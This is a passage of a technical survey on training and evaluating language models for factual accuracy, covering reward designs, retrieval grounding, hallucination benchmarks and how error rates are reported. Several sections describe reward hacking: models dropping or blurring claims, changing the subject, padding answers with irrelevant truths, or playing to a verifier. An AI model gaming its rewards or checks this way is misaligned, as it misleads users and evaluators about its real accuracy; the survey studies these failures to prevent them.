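Using more accurate text as the preferred answer can backfire. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, gave Llama-2-7B access to retrieved documents, which raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used those better biographies to train the same model to write without documents:

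| Training | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Imitating the document-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, its own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, document-based biographies preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

In the last row, every preferred biography came from the more accurate source, yet the trained model made over 50% more errors than the untrained one. Lin and colleagues think the document-based biographies contained facts the model did not know, so training taught it to state unfamiliar details. Wei and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the harm that ordinary fine-tuning did on short questions.

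Lin and colleagues built their training data from the model's own answers wherever a prompt called for facts. A language model first sorted the prompts, so that a request for a history of coffee was used for factuality training and a request for a story about a pig on the moon was not. For factual prompts, they added pairs of answers ranked by factual precision to the usual pairs ranked by how well the answers followed instructions. They discarded a factuality pair if one answer followed instructions much better than the other. On Llama-2-70B, this raised FActScore by 5.6 points over standard training. On general prompts, a judge preferred the new model's answers 51.2% of the time.

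Training on ranked pairs still treats each answer as a unit. If the preferred biography contains three false claims, DPO makes those more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence as correct or incorrect, then training only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers.

Both versions usually use answers collected before training, so the pairs do not contain the new errors the model makes as it changes. Reinforcement learning scores fresh answers throughout training, but this also gives the model more opportunity to exploit the score.

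### How a model can raise its precision

The easiest way for a model to raise its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is to make fewer claims. Suppose a model can make ten claims about a chemist with a 95% chance of being right on each, and ten more with an 80% chance. If it makes only the first ten, its expected precision is 95%, and it gives 9.5 correct claims on average. If it makes all twenty, it gives 17.5 correct claims on average, but its expected precision drops to 87.5%. Under a reward for precision alone, the model gains by leaving out any claim that is less likely to be right than the average of the rest, even if that claim is probably true.

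A model can also avoid errors by being vague. A biography that says Ilse Brandt "worked with other scientists" and "published research" is less likely to be wrong than one that names her colleagues and papers.

A model can also change the subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw this in early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes. In the extreme case they describe, a model could answer every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article.

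### Combining precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed a reward to close off these shortcuts. Let *T* be the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from an answer and *F* the number it finds supported. Then

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, with each further claim adding less than the one before. *R* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

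With both weights at 0.1, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 that the judge prefers receives a reward of 0.86 + 0.29 + 0.10 = 1.25. Doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07, the same as raising precision by seven percentage points.

The checking had to be fast enough to run on every training answer, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore's steps in parallel. This cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, but the verifier alone required 32 high-end graphics processors.

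They started with Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 3,000 prompts, the model wrote ten answers, each with its reasoning, and they fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest precision. They then ran GRPO on another 4,000 prompts, with four answers to each. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a larger gap in reward has a larger effect.

The table shows averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so a rate below 50% suggests that answers got worse overall.

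| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
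| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show the reward hacking most clearly. Rewarding detail as well as precision produced the highest precision, more supported claims than rewarding precision alone, and the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to precision instead raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two percentage points.

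Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers. Here the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of supported claims rose. Their formula may help explain why the model did not cut more. The added 1 lowers the score of answers with very few claims, even when every claim is supported. A fully supported answer scores 0.5 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty.

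Their main model uses the fourth row's weights, with the detail term switched off. It raised precision by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The full reward with a small weight for detail produced more supported claims at slightly lower precision, and they consider either setting reasonable. Results varied around the average, and the main model's win rate was 47.1% on a set of especially hard prompts.

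DPO on the same starting model reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues credit both their reward and fresh answers for the difference. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, because they chose the DPO pairs for precision and similar length, without considering relevance. Reinforcement learning with precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so the relevance term seems to account for much of the gap.

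No one checked these results by hand, because of the cost. VeriScore both supplied the reward and measured the outcome, but it used different language models for each, and the judge used in training was much weaker than GPT-4o. Using different models makes it less likely that the trained model learned one verifier's quirks, but it could still have learned to exploit weaknesses that both versions share.

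Other researchers have used different reward terms to control length. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist prepared in advance for each question with a score from a model of human preferences and a penalty for answers that are too long or repetitive.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose contradiction check was one of the proxies described earlier, gave up partial credit altogether. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, works as follows:

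1. Before training, GPT-4.1 selects real user prompts that call for checkable facts. The researchers drop any prompt for which their web search finds fewer than three usable pages.
2. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt.
3. The verifier, the open model Qwen3-32B, checks each answer once against the pages stored for its prompt. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.
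4. GRPO makes the answers that passed more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour.

The training objective is

average reward − β*D*

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent and the verifier catches all of them. An answer with 10 claims then has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing, and one with 20 claims has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance. Both answers have an expected precision of 95%, so the binary reward favours brevity more strongly than a reward based on precision does.

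A reward given only when every claim in an answer is correct pushes hardest against the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose an answer has 19 claims that are each 97% likely to be right and one that is 50% likely. If errors are independent, the answer passes 28% of the time. Removing the doubtful claim doubles that to 56%, while removing one of the others raises it only to 29%. A model that can identify its doubtful claims therefore gains the most reward by dropping them.

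Still, including a true claim never increases the reward. An answer with no factual claims, such as "I don't know", always earns 1. In the earlier formula for abstention rewards, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, which gives a confidence threshold of 100%, so to maximize this reward alone, a model should answer only when it is certain.

The drift penalty is what keeps the detail in. In theory, the objective is highest when the model gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

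π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*/β)

where *r* is the answer's reward. All passing answers have the same *r*, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. A detailed answer that passes keeps its original odds against a short one that passes. Suppose the original model wrote the 10-claim and 20-claim answers equally often. With a β as small as the ones used here, failing answers would almost vanish, and the longer version would make up about 37% of the output instead of 50%. Long answers become less common but do not disappear.

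Real training only approximates this solution. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied β, a value of 0.001 produced short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 restored the detail. The formula predicts almost no difference between those two values. Their main runs used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the right value of β probably depends on the model, and a developer would have to find it by trial. They also set a rule to stop training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. That rule helps protect quality, but it means some of the reported tests also influenced when training stopped.

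### Results on Qwen3

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The two middle columns show the percentage of unsupported claims in biographies and in answers to WildHallucination, a set of prompts about real people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares answers to general requests, with a correction for length.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | AlpacaEval |
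|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 |
| RL, general quality score | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| RL, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made hallucination worse. In an example from the paper, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on its 10-point scale. DPO reduced hallucination a little, and both factual rewards reduced it much more.

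For long answers, the binary reward's main advantage over VeriScore, a continuous reward, was that it better preserved answer quality. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. The binary reward was clearly better at reducing hallucination on biographies, but the two rewards were almost equal on WildHallucination, the other long-answer test. The difference in quality was narrower for the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the binary reward and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore.

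The VeriScore baseline seems to have lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary. If so, the comparison shows only that the binary reward beats a continuous precision reward, which is known to damage quality. The binary reward may not beat the best continuous reward available.

The biographies also got shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. This fits the example with one doubtful claim, and it suggests that the model could already to some extent tell its reliable claims from its guesses.

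The same ability carried over to short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places of varying fame, the trained model declined 55.2% of questions when the prompt allowed it to. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, compared with 43.6% under the VeriScore reward. Accuracy on the questions that the model did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model guessed less often without losing its ability to answer correctly. It still answered some questions, even though the theoretical threshold of 100% might have led it to decline them all.

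### Why whole answers and contradictions matter

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward is harder to exploit because a change in style earns no partial credit. Their own comparisons suggest that this is only part of the explanation. They tested three intermediate designs:

- giving 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest;
- rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict;
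- having the same verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10.

All three alternatives lowered the quality of general answers. The first was binary but still sensitive to style, and the second led the model to add true but less relevant statements. With the third, the model learned what kind of writing the verifier scored higher. Only an all-or-nothing reward based on a single check of the whole answer avoided these problems.

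As the example of Brandt's goats showed, the check passes any claim that the stored pages do not cover, whether or not it is true. By the calculation above, the model therefore gains nothing by removing such a claim. It could even learn to replace checkable details with obscure ones.

The biographies show little sign that the model learned to invent claims the stored pages would not contradict, since the final evaluation counted all unsupported claims as errors and found far fewer of them. This may be because the model has no access to the stored pages and so cannot predict which inventions are safe. Dropping doubtful claims in general may be easier to learn. This protection would be weaker on consistently poorly documented subjects, where the model could learn that almost nothing it says will be contradicted.

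### Marking doubtful steps before answering

In reinforcement learning with these rewards, the model must infer which claims caused a low score. *Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, presents calibration-aware generation, a method that gives the model this information directly. It is designed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model may include uncertain facts in its reasoning, but learns to leave them out of the answer.

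The training data take four steps to build:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each of 5,000 questions.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A program marks the step "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a set cut-off and "unreliable" if it does not.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what depends on reliable steps, softening or removing the rest, and adding nothing new.
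4. The researchers insert the marks into the reasoning and pair it with the rewritten answer.

Fine-tuning then trains the model to produce both the marked reasoning and the rewritten answer. Afterward, the model writes the marks itself, without consulting any documents.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5, which had also written the rewrites, judged that the original reasoning and answer fully supported 96% of them. Rewriting avoids the problem that Lin and colleagues found because the training answers are more accurate than the originals but contain few facts that the model had not produced itself.

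The cut-off works like a confidence threshold, applied to each step instead of the whole answer. The researchers tried cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.6 and got the best results around 0.4 to 0.5. Lower values let in more errors, and higher ones removed too much useful material.

Smaller models went through a second training stage. The small model writes its own marked reasoning and answer, and a larger trained model computes the probability it would have given each successive piece of that text. The small model then adjusts its own probabilities to match.

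To test whether the marks affect the answer, the researchers randomly changed some of them before the model wrote its conclusion. Answers grew longer when they marked unreliable steps as reliable and shorter when they marked reliable steps as unreliable. The model was therefore using the marks to select what to include.

The table compares the results on five sets of prompts. Precision and recall are VeriScore's measures, and the score combines them for each answer before averaging.

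| Training | Qwen3-8B: precision / recall / score | Llama-3.1-8B: precision / recall / score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 / 79.4 / 65.6 | 62.9 / 67.7 / 61.5 |
| Abstaining on whole questions | 32.5 / 32.1 / 30.2 | 26.7 / 25.4 / 24.2 |
| RL, VeriScore with detail and relevance | 60.3 / 78.0 / 65.2 | 63.0 / 80.6 / 68.0 |
| RL, binary reward | 62.7 / 76.2 / 65.8 | 62.6 / 81.0 / 68.1 |
| Marked reasoning | 70.8 / 73.1 / 69.1 | 70.4 / 79.0 / 71.8 |
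| Marked reasoning and second stage | 69.7 / 76.8 / 70.6 | – |

Training a model to abstain on whole questions works badly for long answers, because a refusal contains no supported claims and scores 0. Marking the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's precision by more than ten percentage points, while its recall fell by about six. Llama's precision and recall both rose.

The answers from the three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter, while the reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%. A six-point drop in recall may understate how much detail a user loses. Because VeriScore caps recall, a model that used to give twice the typical number of supported claims could lose half of them without its recall falling. The researchers acknowledge a slight bias towards caution but call the loss of information minimal.

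### Conflicting results for the same rewards

The two reinforcement learning rows in that table also report outside reruns of the earlier methods, with much less favourable results than the original papers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that precision rose by 23.1 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. In the rerun, it rose by 0.1, and most of the improvement was in recall. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that the binary reward reduced the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. In the rerun, the share rose slightly, from 69.3% to 70.4%.

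The experiments differ in several ways. The rerun used GPT-5 inside VeriScore for evaluation, used different test prompts, and used a Llama model that had already been trained to write out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to settings such as β, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. A poorly tuned run could easily miss an improvement the method can produce.

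But the differences in evaluation are unlikely to explain the whole gap on biographies, where both teams started from the same Qwen model and measured nearly the same thing. Either the rerun did not reproduce the training properly, or the gain depends on details that another team would struggle to get right. A developer should therefore not expect a new run to match the original figures. Both original teams have released their training code, so other researchers can test which explanation is correct.

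## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

The binary reward described earlier uses documents only to grade answers, so the model never reads them. In retrieval grounding, the model reads the documents itself and can look a fact up instead of recalling it. Researchers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It usually has four steps:

1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
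2. A search program returns documents or passages.
3. The model writes an answer based on them.
4. It cites a source for each claim, so that a reader can check it.

If a user asks when Ilse Brandt was born, the model can search for her name, find her encyclopedia entry, answer 1913 and link to the entry.

### True and supported

A citation also makes a claim easier to check. The checker can read a single source and decide whether it supports the claim, rather than having to find out whether the claim is true, which may require a wide search. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the citation fixes the reference world.

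But whether a claim is supported doesn't determine whether it is true. The table shows the four possible combinations, using invented claims about Brandt.

| | Cited source supports it | Cited source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Born in 1913, citing the encyclopedia | Kept bees on the roof, citing the encyclopedia |
| False | Born in 1931, citing an obituary with a misprint | Kept goats on the roof, citing the encyclopedia |

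A check for support accepts both claims about her birth, including the false one that comes from the misprint, and rejects both claims about animals, including the true one about bees.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only web browser. It could search Bing, open pages, scroll and save quotations as references for its answer. The researchers first trained it to imitate people using the same browser. Other people then compared pairs of answers, partly on whether the references supported the claims, and the researchers trained it further on these comparisons. They wanted references so that the judges would not have to research every question themselves.

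WebGPT answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

In 2022, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind built GopherCite, a model that had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google. A program restricted the model's output so that the quotation always matched the page. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite's answers met both standards on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of Reddit questions. When it declined to answer the one-third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

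Both teams found that good evidence did not guarantee a true answer. WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable websites when asked about popular misconceptions. Its developers also warned that a more capable model might choose the evidence most likely to convince a judge, even if other evidence contradicted it. GopherCite falsely answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and supported the answer with a genuine quotation about the company's slogan.

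### How HalluHard tests support

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on harder questions in *HALLUHARD*. The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half the questions on research papers come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model is prompted to cite sources for its factual claims.

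Fan and colleagues call a claim a hallucination if it lacks adequate grounding, even if it is true. Outside coding, this means failing either of two checks. The reference check covers whether the cited source exists and whether the model gave its details correctly. The content check covers whether the source supports the claim.

One example is a model's claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cites the right paper with the right details, so the claim passes the reference check. But it fails the content check because SimpleQA's creators required answers that do not change over time.

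To check a claim, a program searches the web in up to five rounds, usually opening up to two web pages and one PDF per round. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and a language model uses them to give a verdict. If the model cannot decide, another model with its own search tool takes over. Reading full documents matters because search-result snippets often omit the sentence that would settle the claim.

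Coding answers seldom cite sources, so the judge reads the whole response. It marks a response as a hallucination if the response tells the user to install a nonexistent package, or imports or calls a nonexistent function. For example, a response might call `pandas.read_jsonl`, which is not in the pandas library.

Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts. An older method that reads only search snippets agreed with the consensus on 94.0% and 81.8%, respectively. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content verdicts, so some of the judge's disagreements may be over claims that people would also dispute. Even so, disagreeing with people on one content verdict in eight can shift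 a hallucination rate by several percentage points. The students also checked only one of the four domains.

### How much search helped

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three domains with citations and took five claims from each response, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model in each domain. For coding, they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 responses. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

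| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5: without / with search | GPT-5.2-thinking: without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% / 33.0% | 33.5% / 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% / 29.6% | 75.3% / 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% / 29.2% | 74.0% / 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% / 29.0% | 32.2% / 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% / 30.2% | 53.8% / 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate. That average combines two measures, because the coding figure is a share of responses and the others are shares of claims. Excluding coding, search reduced Claude's average from 71.5% to 30.6%. The small increases with search for Claude on coding and GPT-5.2 on legal cases could be due to chance.

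Without search, Claude had to cite papers from memory, and a true statement with the wrong paper attached counted as a hallucination. The 84% rate is therefore not the share of its statements about research that were false. Some of the improvement with search comes from better citations, and the benchmark does not measure how many more statements were true.

Sampling five claims per response keeps long and short answers comparable, but it does not measure what an answer leaves out. A model could score well by making only safe, general claims, as it could under a reward for precision.

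Without search, average rates for the other models ranged from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. Larger models in the same family had lower rates. Anthropic's three models, from smallest to largest, had rates of 79.5%, 65.6% and 60.0%. Four open-weight configurations scored between 75.8% and 80.1%. Fan and colleagues did not test Google's Gemini models with search because their judge could not open the links these models returned.

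Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2 but made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek's model. More reasoning did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. With more reasoning, both models wrote longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more chances for mistakes.

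### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two checks separately. Search reduced Claude's reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. A claim can fail both checks, such as when the cited paper does not exist. The last column of the table gives the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failures, which is the share of claims that cited a real source correctly but went beyond what it supports.

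| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Reference correct, content unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

With search, Claude and GPT-5.2 nearly stopped citing wrong or nonexistent papers. Search also halved the share of Claude's claims that misrepresented a correctly cited source, but it barely reduced that share for GPT-5.2. About half of GPT-5.2's claims with a correct reference still lacked support in that source. These errors are harder for a user to notice because the link works and leads to a relevant paper.

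Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on what the model must read to find each kind of fact. Many web pages repeat a paper's title and authors, but its detailed findings usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model could therefore find the right paper, read a short description of it and fill in the rest.

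Claude also cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Fan and colleagues think this difference in sources probably explains the difference in content failures. If so, Claude's lower rate does not necessarily mean that it reads more carefully. Ordinary web pages are easier to open than PDFs, and general claims are easier to support than detailed ones, but a researcher might still prefer a paper.

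### How early errors return

In the domains that require citations, models hallucinated more in later turns. Each new answer depends on the whole conversation, including the model's earlier mistakes, so an invented reference in the first answer can look like an established source by the third. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later.

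Repetition may not explain the whole increase, since at least 80% of the incorrect references did not reappear. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more detail. In coding, where follow-up questions tended to narrow the task from building a program to fixing one function, hallucinations became less common in later turns. Researchers could separate the two causes by correcting the first answer before continuing the conversation and checking whether later answers improved.

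### Where grounding fails

Sometimes the search finds no useful document, or finds one that the model cannot open. This is most likely for obscure subjects, where models also tend to guess. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes such subjects as a "dangerous middle zone". A separate experiment used 350 short questions about invented artworks and papers and about obscure real ones. Models often declined the questions about invented items but hallucinated more about the real ones. Fan and colleagues, who ran the experiment, think that a real but obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, which makes models more likely to guess.

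Better search does not help when the retrieved document is wrong. A model that copies the misprinted date from Brandt's obituary has done all four steps correctly. HalluHard would accept the claim, because its content check only compares the claim with the source. To catch the error, someone has to compare several sources and decide which to trust. That requires the conflict policy, which a simple check for support does not need.

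A model can also misread a good document. HalluHard cannot always distinguish this from failing to open the document, since both produce a real citation with unsupported content. Tests that supply the text directly isolate the reading step. The company Vectara has tracked such errors since 2023. Its researchers found existing detectors too limited, so their paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced FaithJudge, which shows a judge model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. FaithJudge covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data.

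Finally, a model may answer even when the documents do not contain the answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) tested this by asking models for a figure that was missing from a long document. On 204 questions, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others. It is also easier to recognise that a figure is missing than that a passage only seems to answer the question.

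### Training a model to decline despite having documents

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decline questions they could not answer reliably from the supplied documents. For each question, every method received the same five Wikipedia passages, so the experiment tested only how models use search results.

They started from TruthRL's three rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and changed them in two ways. The reward for an answer now depends on the model's confidence *q*, measured as the average probability it gave to the words, or parts of words, in its response. With *z* again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

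2*z* − 1 − 0.5(*q* − *z*)²

A wrong answer therefore receives about −1.41 if the model's confidence was 90% and about −1.05 if it was 30%.

The reward for abstaining depends on the other responses to the same question. The program counts the correct and wrong answers in the group and estimates the probability *B* that the model's true accuracy on the question is below 50%. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The reward for abstaining is then

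0.5(2*B* − 1)

If a group contains one correct answer and four wrong ones, *B* is about 0.89, so the reward for abstaining is about 0.39. With four correct answers and one wrong one, the reward for abstaining is about −0.39. If every response is an abstention, *B* is 0.5 and the reward is 0.

If we ignore the confidence term, this keeps TruthRL's 50% confidence threshold but strengthens the incentives on both sides of it. When the model is clearly unreliable on a question, the reward for abstaining approaches 0.5, so the model would need 75% confidence to justify an answer. When the model is clearly reliable, the reward approaches −0.5, and it would need only 25%.

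Zhang and colleagues tested two models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They reported the accuracy of the answers given, the share of responses that were not wrong, and the difference between correct and wrong answers. The shares in the table are derived from these measures and averaged over the three datasets.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong / declined |
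|---|---|---|
| None, told to decline if unsure | 32.9% / 30.7% / 36.5% | 39.4% / 35.3% / 25.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.8% / 46.1% / 0.1% | 55.3% / 44.7% / 0.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 42.2% / 20.3% / 37.5% | 38.3% / 22.9% / 38.8% |
| CalibraRL | 36.0% / 14.2% / 49.8% | 40.0% / 19.2% / 40.8% |

Compared with TruthRL's reward, CalibraRL raised accuracy on the questions the models answered from 64.6% to 68.7% for Llama and from 60.3% to 65.2% for Qwen. Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama's error rate fell by 6.1 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 6.2 points. CalibraRL is therefore better for Llama only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than giving a correct one.

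CalibraRL also reduced average calibration error by 30.8%, from 0.349 before training to 0.242. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine several passages, the error was still about 0.34 for both models. Removing either change to the reward lowered the accuracy of Llama's answers by less than two percentage points.

Jha and colleagues had to fine-tune a model to abstain before reinforcement learning could reward it for abstaining. Here, starting with such fine-tuning made the results worse, probably because both models already declined at least a quarter of the questions when told to decline if unsure, so there were plenty of abstentions to reward.

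The main results do not separate questions whose retrieved passages contained the answer from those whose passages did not. A model may have declined to answer because the search had failed, or because it could not understand a useful passage. CalibraRL rewards both in the same way, since its program only counts how often the model's answers were right. This reward is enough to reduce wrong answers, but the results don't show that the model recognises a failed search.

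### Testing with and without search

Many hallucination tests turn search off, and a developer can fairly object that few people use such a system, since popular chatbots can search the web and their developers train them to do so. On FActScore's biography questions, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives error rates between 3.7% and 37.7% for seven of the company's models. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates between 1.0% and 5.7% for five of them. A ranking based only on the test without browsing could mislead someone choosing a chatbot.

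The reason to test a model without search is that it cannot look up every sentence it writes. An agent, a model that carries out a long task in many steps, may produce thousands of statements while it plans, writes code and reports its progress. Searching takes time and money, as the cost of VeriScore's checks showed, and the results take up some of the limited text the model can process at once. The model therefore has to rely on memory for most statements and search only when its confidence is low, so it may never check the errors it makes with high confidence.

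These arguments support different tests. Researchers who want to know how often users will receive false answers should test the whole system with its tools. If they also want to know whether the model uses those tools when it needs to, they need to record which claims it looked up and compare the error rates for those claims and the rest. The first test should include hard questions, as HalluHard's results show. The GPT-5 family had error rates of about 1% without search on LongFact, a set of questions on well-documented subjects, while GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 38.2% on HalluHard even with search.

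## Checking that a measured reduction is real

When a developer reports that training has halved a model's hallucination rate, the model may be making half as many errors. Or it may be answering fewer questions, leaving out detail, or making errors that the verifier misses. Six checks help tell these apart. The first needs only counts the developer already has, but most of the others need new tests.

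### Fix the denominator

Researchers calculate an error rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by one of three denominators. Suppose two models each get 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong and declines 5. Model B gets 30 right and 14 wrong and declines 56.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, among all questions | 45/100 = 45% | 14/100 = 14% |
| Wrong, among attempted questions | 45/95 = 47% | 14/44 = 32% |
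| Wrong, among questions not answered correctly | 45/50 = 90% | 14/70 = 20% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 5 | 16 |

A developer who replaced A with B could truthfully report that hallucination had fallen by 69%, 33% or 78%, depending on the rate used. The chance that a question gets a false answer fell by 69%. The chance that an answer is false, which matters to someone who has just received one, fell by 33%. How often the model guesses when it cannot give the right answer fell by 78%.

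The error rate among questions a model does not answer correctly can rise even when the model makes fewer errors. If a model goes from 50 right, 25 wrong and 25 declined to 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined, this rate rises from 50% (25 of 50) to 67% (20 of 30).

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, uses this third rate in a widely followed benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were too easy or ambiguous. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

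The tested model has no search tool, and the prompt tells it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers in those four groups, then

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

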